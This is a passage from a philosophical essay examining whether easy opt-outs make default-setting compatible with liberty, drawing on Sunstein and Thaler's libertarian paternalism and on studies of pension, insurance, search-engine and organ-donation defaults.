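# Does an easy opt-out make default-setting compatible with liberty?

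## The claim that an easy opt-out preserves freedom

Libertarian paternalism is the view that governments, employers and other institutions may steer people towards what is judged better for them, as long as people remain free to choose otherwise. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler set out the view in 2003. Its standard tool is the default, the option that applies to anyone who makes no active choice.

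Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron*, give an example from their own employer, the University of Chicago. After a change in American tax law allowed employees to pay for workplace parking from pre-tax income, the university announced that it would deduct parking fees this way for everyone who did not tell the payroll department otherwise (Plan A). It could instead have announced the change and asked employees who wanted the new treatment to return a form (Plan B). Both plans offer the same two options on the same terms, and differ only in what happens to employees who do nothing.

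Parking cost as much as $1,200 a year, every employee seemed to gain from paying before tax, and returning a form takes almost no effort. Standard economic theory therefore predicts that every employee would pay before tax under either plan. Sunstein and Thaler suspect that under Plan B many of their colleagues, and probably they themselves, would still have the form buried somewhere in their offices and would be paying substantially more for parking. The university never tried Plan B, so this is a guess, but they support it with pension studies. In one, initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 per cent once enrolment became automatic.

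The university example also favours the claim, because apparently nobody there had a reason to prefer the after-tax deduction, so nobody needed to opt out. The question of liberty is harder when some people would be better off without the default. Sunstein and Thaler mention such a case, in which an employer enrols a cash-strapped worker in a savings plan and he never uses his right to leave.

### The terms

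An opt-out is the act of leaving a default for another available arrangement, or the right to do so. Plan A would usually be called an opt-out scheme and Plan B an opt-in scheme, but the labels depend on the starting point. An employee who returns the form under Plan B also leaves a default, which is to pay after tax.

In their 2008 book *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein use the term "choice architecture" for the setting in which a choice is presented, including its order, wording and defaults. A nudge is a feature of that setting that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding options or significantly changing economic incentives. It must also be "easy and cheap to avoid". Barton and Grüne-Yanoff (2015), in *From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging*, find the language of easy avoidance and freedom of choice vague, and they have a point, since the book's definition gives no measure of ease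 or cheapness. The definition does clearly exclude taxes, subsidies and fines, as Sunstein (2018) later repeated in *Misconceptions about nudges*.

Libertarian paternalism holds that a planner may try to influence people's choices in order to make them better off, but that people should generally be free to opt out of whatever arrangement the planner has specified. A planner is anyone who designs rules, procedures or information for others, including personnel managers as well as ministers. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff use "libertarian paternalism" more narrowly, for the advocacy of government nudges that aim at the good of the person nudged. Neither usage covers a default that makes people organ donors, because it benefits somebody else. Sunstein and Thaler call that libertarian benevolence, and defend it in much the same way.

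### The argument in steps

The easy-exit claim is that setting a default leaves people's freedom intact if leaving it is easy and cheap. Sunstein and Thaler never lay it out formally, but their reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. Some default is unavoidable.
2. Setting a default removes no option from the choice set, that is, from the options open to a person.
3. Leaving the default is cheap.
4. So setting the default reduces no one's freedom.

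The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a planner can reduce people's freedom only by removing an option or making it harder or more expensive to reach. Sunstein and Thaler acknowledge in a footnote that a "more robust" libertarianism would reject this and minimise influences on choice. They set that view aside, arguing that such influences are often impossible to avoid and that more choices are not always better than fewer. They hope to have no real quarrel with libertarians, since anyone may opt out. Another footnote discusses autonomy, the idea that people are entitled to make their own choices even when they err. Sunstein and Thaler think the right to opt out adequately addresses this concern too, although people who hold it mean something rather different by freedom than libertarians do.

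An influence can preserve freedom and still be wrong. Sunstein and Thaler think even committed libertarians should find automatic enrolment unobjectionable because it forces nobody to do anything, but their best-known example shows that this is not enough. The customers of a cafeteria tend to take more of the items that come early in the line. The director, who has noticed this, could arrange the food for the customers' good, at random, to make them as obese as possible, or to match what she thinks they would choose on their own. Suppose she chooses to make them obese. The fruit is still there at the same price, a few steps further on, so by the argument above her customers are exactly as free as they would be in a healthy cafeteria. Yet Sunstein and Thaler take it for granted that nobody would advocate her policy. It is objectionable because of its aim and likely results, and the customers'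 right to walk on to the fruit does not change that.

An influence can also be right even if it reduces freedom. Sunstein and Thaler accept that it is sometimes advisable to impose significant costs on people who reject the option the planner prefers, or even to deny them the choice. Sunstein similarly wrote in 2018 that a measure imposing significant material costs may well be justified, but that it is not a nudge.

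The premise that defaults are unavoidable helps show that setting them is acceptable, but not that it preserves freedom. On this view of freedom, a default that leaves every option open and trivially easy to choose preserves freedom whether or not the planner could have avoided setting one. If it did reduce freedom, her lack of an alternative would excuse her but would not make the people affected any freer.

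### How much leaving may cost

Sunstein and Thaler concede that the burden of exercising choice forms "a continuum rather than a sharp dichotomy". A planner who is especially keen on free choice will put almost no burden on people who opt out, while one who is especially confident of his judgements about welfare will impose a real one. They call both planners libertarian paternalists and change only the emphasis, stressing "libertarian" for the first and "paternalist" for the second.

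Jeremy Waldron, reviewing Sunstein in The New York Review of Books, illustrates the same continuum with a soda counter. Customers who order a soda get a medium cup. They can get a large one if they go out of their way to insist, but without a tray it will be awkward to carry to the table. The management could make the large soda a little harder to get each week, and there would be no particular week when it stopped being available.

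Sunstein and Thaler rank the possibilities. The lowest is minimal paternalism, in which a planner sets a default to influence behaviour but people can depart from it with little or no effort or expense. The parking plan is an example. They describe this form as "maximally libertarian" and call it the only inevitable form of paternalism. They also list required choice, in which there is no default and a person must state a choice to proceed.

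Procedural constraints come higher up. Here the planner surrounds the exit with steps meant to ensure that anyone who takes it does so voluntarily and after thought. The main example is the Age Discrimination in Employment Act, the American statute that protects older workers. A retiring employee may give up the right to bring claims under the Act, usually at the employer's request, but keeps the right by default. For a waiver to be valid:

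- the agreement must refer specifically to rights or claims under the Act;
- the employee must receive written advice to consult a lawyer;
- the employee must have at least 21 days to consider the agreement;
- the agreement must allow at least seven days after signature in which to revoke it.

Leaving the protected position takes paperwork and usually some weeks, while an employee who regrets leaving can return within the revocation period simply by changing his mind. Sunstein and Thaler say that these hurdles significantly raise the burdens of waiver, but conclude that the Act still preserves freedom of choice. It may, but this exit is hardly "easy and cheap", so the 2003 article seems to count as libertarian some arrangements that would fail the 2008 test for a nudge.

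Substantive constraints go further, because the planner sets the terms on which people may opt out. Under the Fair Labor Standards Act, workers may give up their right not to work more than forty hours a week, but only for time and a half. Under the Model Employment Termination Act, a proposed statute that would protect employees from dismissal without cause, the two sides may waive the protection only if the employer promises to pay one month's salary for each year worked on any dismissal not based on poor performance. An employer cannot avoid these terms by completing paperwork. Sunstein and Thaler grant that the Model Act is less libertarian than it might be, and they measure how much less by how far the prescribed terms differ from those the parties would otherwise have reached.

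At the high end, the burden of opting out becomes prohibitive, and a "thin line" separates libertarian paternalists from ordinary ones. A law that requires drivers to wear seat belts, with a large fine and real enforcement, is non-libertarian, although a determined driver can still go without a belt and pay the fine. Sunstein and Thaler say that the law approaches libertarianism as the expected fine approaches zero, and that in this sense "penalties are always prices".

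Treating a penalty as a price weakens the easy-exit claim somewhat. On that view, hardly any rule removes an option, since even a banned act remains available to anyone willing to bear the punishment. The premise that no option disappears is then true of nearly every rule, and cannot distinguish a default from a prohibition. The claim therefore depends on the premise that leaving is easy. Sunstein and Thaler give no threshold for how easy it must be, and because ease is a matter of degree, any threshold will be somewhat arbitrary.

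The burden of opting out is also probably not the only thing that matters. Suppose a driver without a seat belt has a one in a thousand chance of a $100 fine on each trip. The expected cost is ten cents, which many people would gladly pay to avoid a form from the payroll department. Still, the driver is breaking the law, while the employee who returns the parking form is exercising a right. Someone who thinks of freedom as the absence of another's authority to stop you will see a difference between the two cases that doesn't depend on the size of the burden.

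### Whether defaults are unavoidable

Sunstein and Thaler argue forcefully for the remaining premise, that some default must exist. The university had to deduct parking fees one way or the other, and the cafeteria has to put something first. They say no law of nature makes zero the proper pension contribution for a worker who has not filled in a form. The legal system needs defaults too. They borrow an example from the legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Douglas Melamed, who point out that when the victim of a car accident bears the loss, it is because the state has freed the injurer from liability and will protect him if the victim's friends try to take compensation. Contract law has to settle whether an employer may dismiss a worker at will when the parties have not specified this. People tend not to notice that these are rules because they look natural.

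So far this seems right. But Sunstein and Thaler also say that because both enrolment rules affect what employees do, neither is more objectionable as meddling than the other. That does not follow, because two arrangements can both have effects even if someone chose only one of them for its effects.

The slide is easier to see in their use of the word "paternalism". By their own definition, a policy is paternalistic if it attempts to influence people's choices in a way that will make them better off. When they argue that paternalism is inevitable, however, they mean any intervention that affects what people choose. A cafeteria director who draws lots for the order of the dishes affects what people eat without trying to influence their choices. Paternalism as they define it is therefore avoidable, even if avoiding it would be silly. Barton and Grüne-Yanoff separate the two by reserving "nudge"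 for deliberate interventions on the choice architecture, and they treat the intention as morally relevant. On their usage, a planner can refrain from nudging even though choice architecture is unavoidable. Sunstein still held in 2018 that a great deal of nudging is inevitable, since any government with offices and websites will be doing it, but he added that "some nudging is optional", such as warnings and public education campaigns.

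Defenders can reasonably reply that once the director knows that position affects sales, she is knowingly influencing customers even if she leaves the desserts at the front. She also can't always defer to what customers want, because what they want may depend on what they see first. In that case, trying to benefit them seems better than choosing an arrangement at random. I think this reply justifies choosing a good default over a worse one, but because it only compares defaults with one another, it doesn't justify making any of them harder to leave.

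Sunstein and Thaler recognise that some of the measures they defend are not inevitable. A cafeteria could move its desserts to another room, so that diners have to get up and fetch them. An employer could require a waiting period, and perhaps a talk with an adviser, before an opt-out from the pension plan takes effect. Sunstein and Thaler admit that such measures might make some committed libertarians uncomfortable. They answer that the goal is to help people with self-control, and that the objection from liberty therefore seems weak as long as people remain free to choose. That goal is a reason to accept the waiting period, but an employee who has already thought the matter over and wants his money still has to wait.

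### What the claim leaves open

Returning the parking form takes little effort, yet two professors who understand defaults better than almost anyone expect that they would have failed to do it. Opting out may be harder than it looks, for instance because it takes attention at a busy moment, in which case fewer opt-outs are easy than planners suppose. If it isn't, something besides difficulty keeps people in the default, and an easy opt-out may do little for the people who would be better off using it.

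Staying with a default also doesn't clearly show that people are satisfied with it. Sunstein and Thaler suggest that an uncertain planner might pick whichever default produces the fewest opt-outs, because more people are then satisfied enough to leave it in place. But an employee might leave it in place only because the form to change it is buried in his office.

The same difficulty affects Sunstein and Thaler's other use of the opt-out, as a safeguard against confused or badly motivated planners. It can be a safeguard only if people leave bad defaults more readily than good ones. The planner who sets the default will also often design the opt-out procedure, including the form, the deadline and the office that receives the form.

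## Why people stay when leaving costs little

Sunstein and Thaler doubted that they would have returned even the parking form. But returning a form is only one part of leaving a default, and people who call an opt-out easy are usually thinking only of that part.

### The steps of leaving

Anyone who leaves a default has to get through five steps:

1. notice that there is a choice;
2. learn what the alternatives are;
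3. decide between them;
4. act on the decision, for instance by returning a form or clicking a button;
5. see the act through, by checking that it took effect and putting it right if it didn't.

"Easy and cheap" normally describes the act of opting out, not the work of deciding whether to. An employee may be able to cancel a pension contribution with a two-line email that takes a minute to write. But first she has to know that the company is deducting the money, find out what else she could do with it, and work out how much she can afford to save given her rent and debts, which may take an evening. The parking plan is unusual because employees hardly had to think about which option was better.

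Finding out that a charge is optional and making sure a refusal is honoured can also take more effort than the refusal itself, whether or not anyone intends this. In an essay on his Substack, the economist David Friedman describes a ten-dollar charge on a bill from Oberlin College, where his daughter was a student. The charge paid for students' environmental projects and was optional, but the bill did not say so. Friedman looked it up, sent a cheque for the total minus ten dollars, and wrote to the college president. An administrator apologised, but the college then billed him for the ten dollars, and billed him again after he complained, before the administrator told him to ignore the bill. Oberlin also had an older charge of eight dollars. According to a 2013 letter in the student newspaper, which Friedman quotes, only 13 per cent of students knew that they could get that money back. The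 letter argued against the charge, so the figure may be biased.

Even if most people get through each step of leaving a default, the losses add up. Suppose a hundred people would be better off outside a default, leaving takes five steps, and 80 per cent of those who reach any step get through it. About 33 of them leave. If the step of acting becomes so easy that everyone who reaches it gets through, about 41 leave. (The numbers are invented, and real steps won't be equally hard.) Friedman recalls that Thaler once said he favoured "one-click" libertarian paternalism, meaning that choosing the disfavoured option should cost nothing wherever possible. A single click makes acting nearly effortless, but a person still has to find out that she can opt out and work out whether she wants to.

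Inertia means staying in the present arrangement without having decided to. The term applies to people who stop at any of the steps toward leaving, so it describes what they do without explaining why they stay.

### How much difference a default makes

The default effect is the difference that changing the default alone makes to what people end up with. The rise in pension enrolment from 49 to 86 per cent that Sunstein and Thaler cite comes from *The Power of Suggestion* (Madrian and Shea, 2001). Madrian and Shea studied a large American company with a 401(k) plan, a pension account into which employees pay part of their salary. New employees originally had to sign up for the plan. The company later changed the rule and enrolled new employees at 3 per cent of salary, in a fund it had selected, unless they opted out.

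Choi, Laibson and colleagues put the increase in participation among new hires at 48 percentage points instead of 37, presumably because they compare new hires with earlier hires at a different stage. They also report that participation across the whole company had risen by only 11 points fifteen months after the change, about what one would expect if the new rule applied mainly to new hires.

Madrian and Shea also found that a substantial fraction of the participants hired under automatic enrolment kept both the default 3 per cent contribution rate and the default fund, although few employees hired earlier had picked this combination. About half of new employees used to join without prompting, so some of those at 3 per cent would probably have joined anyway and chosen something else. The default seems to have deterred some people who were ready to choose, as well as enrolling people who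 weren't. The finding doesn't settle whether employees end up with more savings in the long run.

New Jersey and Pennsylvania both let drivers choose between a cheaper car insurance policy with a limited right to sue after an accident and a more expensive one with the full right. Drivers who did nothing got the limited right in New Jersey and the full right in Pennsylvania. Eric Johnson and colleagues reported in 1993 that about 20 per cent of New Jersey drivers acquired the full right, while about 75 per cent of Pennsylvania drivers kept it. This was not an experiment, and the two states may differ in their prices, courts or drivers, but such differences would have to be very large to account for a gap of 55 points.

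The average effect across many studies is smaller, but still considerable. *When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) pooled 58 studies with 73,675 participants and found that a default shifts decisions by 0.68 standard deviations on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.53 to 0.83). Columbia Business School, home to the research centre behind the analysis, says this means that people choosing between two options choose the preselected one about 27 per cent more. If people would otherwise split evenly, roughly 63 per cent take an option when it is the default and 37 per cent when it is not.

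Default effects vary widely around the average. Smith, Goldstein and Johnson wrote in 2013 that they are "both powerful and law-like". White and colleagues quote this in *The Limits of Defaults* (2021), then point out that the meta-analysis has an I² of 98 per cent, which means that an estimated 98 per cent of the spread between results reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance in who took part. Many studies found no effect, or found that people moved away from the default. Friedman also questions the quality of the evidence, citing a review of experiments on choice architecture that found no study reported as preregistered, meaning that its plan of analysis was fixed in advance. The true average could therefore be lower than 0.68. For the easy-exit claim, the variation probably matters more than the average, because nobody can infer from the fact that an option is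 the default how strongly it holds people.

### Forgetting and postponing

People need time and mental effort to notice a choice, understand it and decide. Experiments by White and colleagues suggest that this matters. Defaults that carry out the desired behaviour automatically had a larger advantage when people had little time to decide, and a trivial advantage or none when they had longer. The evidence comes from four experiments, one of them preregistered and with a nationally representative sample, and a meta-analysis that added four pilot experiments.

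That finding suggests that people who stop to think mostly make their own choice, which is encouraging for defenders of defaults. But participants in an experiment on decision time already have the choice in front of them, while an employee with a pension deduction may go for months without anything reminding her of it.

Suppose that leaving a default is free, takes no time and would make people better off, but that each person has only a 5 per cent chance of thinking of it in any given month. After a year, about 54 per cent of them (0.95 to the power of twelve) would still be in the default, and after two years 29 per cent would be, though none of them has any reason to stay. Making it easier to leave would not help them, but one reminder would get them all out.

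Present bias, which means giving extra weight to immediate burdens and benefits, can keep people in a default even if they think about leaving every day. Suppose that opting out takes effort that a person would pay $20 to avoid, that staying costs her $4 a day, and that she weights anything after today at 0.8 of its value. The effort feels like $20 if she acts today and $16 (0.8 × $20) if she plans to act tomorrow. Waiting a day also loses her $4, but the money leaves her account later, so the loss feels like $3.20 (0.8 × $4). Waiting therefore looks better by $0.80.

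The next day she does the same sum and gets the same answer. If she always expects to act the following day, she never acts, and after a year she has lost $1,460 by avoiding an effort worth $20.

She mispredicts her own behaviour. If she realised that putting it off today meant putting it off all year, she would compare an effort of 20 with a felt loss of 1,168 (0.8 × 1,460) and opt out at once. The economists Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, whose 1999 work on procrastination underlies this kind of reasoning, call present-biased people naive if they expect not to be biased in future, and sophisticated if they foresee that they will be. A sophisticated person in this example might delay by one day but not two, because a two-day delay feels like a loss of 6.4 and still saves only 4 in effort.

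A reminder does not help the naive person, because she has not forgotten. A deadline would work, since it removes the option of acting tomorrow. Making the exit easy enough would also work. With the same bias and the same daily loss, she would leave immediately if she minded the effort less than losing $16. If the default cost her only 50 cents a day, she would have to mind the effort less than losing $2, even though staying would still cost her more than $180 in a year. Whether she acts depends on how the effort compares with the loss from one more day, not with the total loss. Defaults that cause small, repeated losses are therefore particularly hard for her to leave, and pension contributions and subscriptions are often of this kind.

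### Advice and losses

Some people stay because they take the default as a recommendation. An employee who doesn't know how much to save may assume that the company picked 3 per cent for a good reason. Madrian and Shea attribute employees' tendency to keep the default partly to inertia and partly to their seeing it as investment advice, which later economists call an endorsement effect. Someone who stays for this reason has arguably made a decision, though a rather passive one. How good that decision is depends on whether the employer meant to give advice. The employer may have chosen 3 per cent simply because few employees would object to so small a deduction.

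People may also measure gains and losses from the default, and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. Suppose a savings plan is worth 150 to an employee, the take-home pay she would give up for it is worth 100, and losses count double for her. If she starts outside the plan, joining brings a gain of 150 and a loss that feels like 200, so she stays out. If she starts inside it, leaving brings a gain of 100 and a loss that feels like 300, so she stays in. In both cases she has noticed the choice, understands it and could switch without effort or expense. The same explanation would fit the car-insurance figures, since a Pennsylvania driver who opts out gives up a right he already has, while a New Jersey driver has to pay more to get it.

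Making exit easier won't do much about either of these causes. Someone who stays because she trusts the planner needs to know why the planner chose the default. It is not obvious what would help someone who stays because she measures losses against the default. Because the two causes respond to different things, an experiment can try to tell them apart.

### An experiment that separates the causes

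*Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior?* (Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani, 2018) reports an experiment with a new savings account for staff at Roshan, Afghanistan's largest mobile phone operator. Roshan already paid salaries into accounts on employees' phones, and could now direct part of each month's pay into savings. The researchers randomly assigned each of 949 employees a default contribution of either 5 per cent of salary or nothing. Separately, they assigned each employee a company match of 0, 25 or 50 per cent of contributions, payable if the employee left the savings untouched for six months.

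Changing the contribution rate was about as easy as a company could make it. Employees could choose any rate from 0 to 10 per cent by telling the human resources department in person or by phone, email or text message. Everyone attended an hour of training and received a personal card with the number to call. Each payday, the company texted employees the amount that had gone into savings. They could also withdraw their own contributions at any time, losing only the match if they did so early.

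After two months, 28 per cent of employees with a default of nothing were contributing, against 68 per cent of those with the 5 per cent default. The 40-point difference varied with the match:

| Company's match | Contributing, default of 0% | Contributing, default of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 48% |
| 25% | 27% | 71% |
| 50% | 57% | 86% |

Without any match, 48 per cent of employees contributed when the default was 5 per cent. When the default was zero, only a 50 per cent match produced a similar level, and Blumenstock and colleagues calculate that this match would have cost the company about $88 per employee over the six months. Even with that match, 39 per cent of the employees whose default was zero were still contributing nothing, and so passed up a good deal of money.

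The lottery made it hard to read the default as advice. The trainers told employees that chance had determined their starting rate, and nobody in a later survey mentioned the employer as a reason for keeping it. If employees had taken 5 per cent as a recommendation, some of those who started at another rate would probably have moved to it, but only 6 of 472 did. Most of those who opted in went straight to the maximum of 10 per cent. When the researchers asked at the end whether the company had assigned the matches at random, 75 per cent said yes, 14 per cent said no and 11 per cent were unsure. Some of the doubters may have taken the default as advice, but that can hardly explain a difference of 40 points.

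Blumenstock and colleagues also think it unlikely that the mechanics of switching held people back. In a telephone survey, 87 per cent of employees said they fully understood the account, and over 70 per cent knew they could change their rate by calling human resources. The second figure is a little less reassuring than the researchers suggest, because up to three in ten employees may not have known the most obvious way to change their rate, even after an hour's training and with the phone number printed on a card.

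If people stayed because they forgot to leave, as in the example of the monthly 5 per cent chance, they would leave gradually throughout the year. At Roshan, a third of employees changed their rate during the opening enrolment period, and virtually nobody did after the end of February. The researchers also tested for forgetting by reminding people. They telephoned a random half of employees every month with questions about their finances and the account, and 3 of 441 changed their rate as a result. They sent another random group a text message with the employee's current rate and the number to call, and 6 of 224 changed. Forgetting seems to explain rather little here, though the company had been sending payday messages all along, so the reminders may not have added much.

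Help with the decision had more effect than the text message. The human resources department offered 469 employees a telephone consultation, in which an officer explained the account, worked out what the employee would receive at different rates, and could change the rate on the spot. Fifty-four of them, or 11.5 per cent, changed their rate. Employees could skip any stage of the call, and 47 of the 54 who switched had asked for help with the calculations, though those already inclined to switch may have been more likely to ask. Even so, the difference between the consultation and the text message suggests that many employees knew they had a choice and how to make it, but did not know which rate they wanted.

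The evidence for present bias is weaker because the researchers could not assign it at random. They measured it by asking employees to choose between real payments at different dates. Employees near the patient end of the scale were 9 percentage points less likely to have stayed at their default than those near the impatient end. The relation is fairly clear but accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in who stayed. In a further test, the researchers offered some employees the consultation immediately and others the same consultation a week later. Acceptance was 73 per cent for the immediate consultation and 79 per cent for the later one, a difference that could easily be chance. The gap was larger among present-biased employees, at about 18 points, as present bias would predict, but it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers added a full set of controls.

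Blumenstock and colleagues conclude that much of the default effect comes from present bias combined with the effort of thinking. In their model, the reward for switching always comes later, and people count the effort of switching, including the effort of deciding, in full if it falls today but only in part if it falls later. The postponing example above works the same way, with most of the $20 representing the effort of thinking. One employee with the 5 per cent default could have changed his rate with a text message. He told the researchers that he had meant to change it in each of the previous six months, but had never found the time to work out how a change would affect his monthly budget.

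Much about why employees stayed remains unexplained. The company offered some of them a consultation, which the researchers describe as a "very heavy-handed treatment", yet nearly nine in ten of those employees did not change their rate. Some of the employees who stayed may simply have been content. The researchers also cannot rule out loss aversion altogether. They note that if people measured losses only against their earlier take-home pay, those with a 5 per cent default and no match should have stopped contributing, but 36 per cent of them stayed at exactly 5 per cent. However, an employee might adopt both his new savings and his remaining pay as reference points within days of the lottery, and any change would then feel like a loss. The account was also a six-month savings product, which is simpler than a pension, and Roshan's employees earned far more than most Afghans.

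The default affected what employees later wanted. After six months the company ended the matches and required everyone to decide whether to go on contributing. Half of those who had started with the 5 per cent default said yes, compared with 40 per cent of those who had started at zero. The first group also considered saving more important and felt somewhat more secure financially. This may be partly because they had learned from experience that they could manage on a little less. Because a default can change what people want, it is harder to judge one by asking them afterwards whether they are glad of it.

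Requiring a decision also made a large difference. Of the 161 employees who had started with no contribution and no match, one had signed up during the first two pay periods. When the company made everyone choose, 34 per cent of the remaining members of that group opted to save, still without a match. Some of them may have changed their minds in the meantime, but it seems unlikely that all of them had been against saving in January, when they could have joined with one phone call.

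### When the alternative is unfamiliar

The employees at Roshan could, with some help, work out what the alternatives were worth. But often a person can only learn what an alternative is worth by trying it, and the default is the reason she hasn't. Google, for example, holds about 90 per cent of the world search market and is the default in most browsers, and changing the setting takes a few clicks. The company has long maintained that competition is "only a click away".

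Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, studied why people keep their default search engine in an experiment with American desktop users in the spring of 2024. They recruited participants online, with a final sample of 1,461, and recorded their searches through a browser extension. One group had to choose a default search engine and received step-by-step guidance on how to set it, so they didn't have to notice the option themselves or work out how to switch. Only 1.2 per cent of Google users in this group moved to Microsoft's Bing, while 14 per cent of the much smaller number of Bing users moved to Google.

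On this evidence, most Google users stay because they think Google is better. Allcott and colleagues tested whether they were right by offering another group of Google users money to use Bing for two weeks, then asking them to choose again without payment. For $10, 58 per cent switched, and a third of those kept Bing when the money stopped. That is about 19 per cent of everyone who received the offer, compared with the 1.2 per cent who chose Bing without having tried it. Two thirds of those who kept Bing reported that it was better than they had expected. Neither an easy opt-out nor a screen that requires a choice is much use to someone who is mistaken about the alternative.

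The researchers offered a third group $10 to make Bing their default for only two days, and 81 per cent accepted. No one reminded them to change back afterwards. Two thirds of those who had switched were still using Bing after one week, 60 per cent after two weeks and 46 per cent after two months. When the researchers asked some of the remaining users why they had stayed, 38 per cent said they preferred Bing, and 42 per cent said they had forgotten to change back or were too lazy to.

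These figures don't fit the simple example of forgetting, in which everyone has the same chance of remembering in each period. If a third of the remaining Bing users had gone back to Google each week, fewer than 4 per cent of the original group would still have been using Bing after two months. Allcott and colleagues instead estimate that switching costs are negligible and that 34 per cent of users are persistently inattentive, which means they never reconsider the setting, however easy it is to change. The other users eventually think about it, and some find that they like Bing.

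Staying with a default costs each person little, but the cost adds up. Allcott and colleagues estimate that if Bing became the default on every browser, its market share would rise by 39 percentage points. The average user would be worse off by $73 a year, because many people would keep using Bing despite strongly preferring Google, even though they could switch in under a minute. These figures are predictions from a model, and the participants were paid online survey takers with more education than the average American. Unlike most people given a new default, they had agreed to it in return for payment, so they might have been expected to remember it better.

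### Following the default to save on information

Friedman offers an explanation, which he credits to his daughter, on which staying with the default is rational. He imagines two firms that differ only in their pension default: one pays 10 per cent of salary into a pension fund unless an employee objects, and the other pays the full salary unless an employee asks for the pension. Switching takes almost no effort in either firm, but working out whether to switch takes a lot. One easy way to find out is to look at what other people do. A firm has plausibly chosen the default that most of its employees prefer, so the default is evidence of their preferences. An employee with no particular reason to think his own preferences differ does well to follow it.

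The first half of this fits the evidence very well. To the extent that the consultations at Roshan worked, they did so by making it easier to work out which rate to choose. Friedman's account differs from that of Blumenstock and colleagues on how people respond to the effort involved. Friedman has them sensibly relying on a substitute, while in the Afghan study they keep meaning to do the calculation and don't.

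The second half, that the default works as a signal, is at most a partial explanation. A default set by lottery carries no information about anyone's preferences, yet it still moved participation by 40 points. The signal may well have mattered more at the company Madrian and Shea studied, where the default was not set by lottery and employees seem to have taken it as advice. Signaling also doesn't explain why some people forgot to change back from Bing. They already knew Google well, and they could not have learned anything new from a setting they had changed themselves for $10. Allcott and colleagues consider whether inattention is a rational way to save effort, and argue from their data that it is not.

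A further difficulty, which Friedman does not discuss, is that the signal is only as good as the firm's knowledge of its employees. If the firm judges their preferences by how many keep the default, and they keep it because they trust the firm's judgement, neither side learns anything from the other. A default that suits hardly anyone could therefore last for years.

Friedman predicts from his account that the default effect should fade once people realise that a government is choosing defaults to steer them, and that employers no longer choose them to match what employees want. People would then have no reason to follow them. The Afghan result suggests that the effect would not disappear entirely, since people there stayed with a default that they mostly believed to be random. But a random default gives people no information about the options, while employees who distrust whoever chose a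 default might take it as a reason to look harder at the alternatives. We cannot tell from a neutral lottery how many would.

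## What a low opt-out rate shows

Very few employees leave a pension plan after their employer enrols them in it automatically. Sunstein and Thaler write that this low opt-out rate "supports (though it does not prove)" the claim that automatic enrolment is good for employees.

Sunstein and Thaler also notice that the argument is hard to reconcile with their wider claim that people often choose badly. If choices are an unreliable guide to welfare, it isn't clear why the choice to stay should count for much. Their answer draws on the American rule that gives anyone who buys from a door-to-door seller three days to cancel. The idea behind the rule is that people decide better once they have had time to think and the salesperson has gone. Similarly, they suggest that an employee who realised on reflection that his employer had "tricked" him into saving too much might take the trouble to opt out.

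Opt-outs should be taken seriously because someone who opts out has probably thought about it, but staying is weaker evidence of a considered choice. A householder who still has the encyclopaedia after three days may have decided that he likes it, or he may have forgotten about the cancellation slip, so few people would treat a low cancellation rate as proof that the encyclopaedias were good value.

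How much a low opt-out rate shows depends on what share of dissatisfied members would leave. If only one in five would, a plan that suits 95 per cent of its members has an opt-out rate of 1 per cent, and a plan that suits only half of them has a rate of 10 per cent, which still looks low.

The company Madrian and Shea studied set a default contribution of 3 per cent. Sunstein and Thaler report that less than 1 per cent of employees hired before the default was introduced had chosen that rate, although a low opt-out rate would have made it look popular. They are less confident about the benefits of the 3 per cent rate than about the benefits of enrolment.

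### The default with the fewest opt-outs

Sunstein and Thaler nevertheless base one of their three rules of thumb for planners on opt-outs, since planners often cannot measure directly what is good for people. A planner can set as the default whatever most people would pick if they had to choose explicitly, require everyone to choose, or set the default that produces the fewest opt-outs.

They point out that the first method may be circular, because what the majority picks may itself depend on the starting point. They do not raise the same worry about counting opt-outs, where it applies at least as strongly, since a low count can result from either inertia or contentment. The rule is partly defensible because it compares opt-outs under two different defaults. If inertia is equally strong in both directions, it lowers both figures, and the difference between them should still partly reflect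 what people want.

Sunstein and Thaler imagine that 10 per cent of drivers opt out of organ donation when the law presumes that they want to donate, and 30 per cent sign up when the law presumes that they don't. They conclude that there is reason to prefer the presumption in favour of donation, "if only because more people are sufficiently satisfied to leave it in place".

Assume that nobody acts against a default merely because it is the default. The 30 per cent who sign up must then want to donate, and would also be donors if donation were the default. The 10 per cent who opt out must want not to donate, and would also stay out if they had to sign up. The remaining 60 per cent go along with whichever default the law sets. Real support for donation could therefore be anywhere from 30 per cent, if all of them would rather not donate, to 90 per cent, if all of them would rather donate. A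 planner who knew only that 10 per cent opt out would know even less, since support could then be anywhere from zero to 90 per cent.

The rule selects donation because 10 is less than 30. Most drivers agree with that choice only if at least a third of the 60 per cent want to donate. That seems quite likely, but the two figures don't guarantee it.

A planner who minimises opt-outs also sets the default for one group of people based on the behaviour of another. The 40 per cent of drivers who act get what they want under either default, though some have to return a form. The default decides the outcome only for the other 60 per cent, who do nothing in either case. The planner can be sure only of reducing paperwork, since 10 per cent of drivers have to return a form instead of 30.

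Sunstein and Thaler report that over 90 per cent of people make their organs available in countries that presume consent, such as Austria and Spain, compared with fewer than 20 per cent in the United States. They doubt that culture explains the gap, and predict that Americans would donate at European rates under a European default. If they are right, more than 70 per cent of Americans would follow either default, and the share who really support donation could be almost anywhere between the two figures. Sunstein and Thaler concede that some people might become donors through inertia, perceived social pressure or confusion. For those who find this objection forceful, they suggest asking every applicant for a driving licence to state a choice.

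They might also say that the 60 per cent have no preference for the default to override. Much of their article argues that people often lack settled preferences, and that the starting point shapes what they want. This would make a default less objectionable, because it could not go against wishes that people don't have. But staying would then be no evidence of satisfaction. A planner can't argue both that people had no view about donation and that their silence shows they approve of it.

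### People who act against a default

The calculation changes if some people reject an option because someone has made it the default. In *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, Arad and Rubinstein (2018) looked for such people among students at six universities in Germany, Israel and the United States. The students imagined working for a firm where they could put up to 8 per cent of their salary into a savings account with an attractive interest rate, but could not withdraw the money for ten years. One group could join an arrangement that would deduct the full 8 per cent every month until they cancelled it. Another group learned that the government had required employers to make this arrangement the default, and that employees could opt out.

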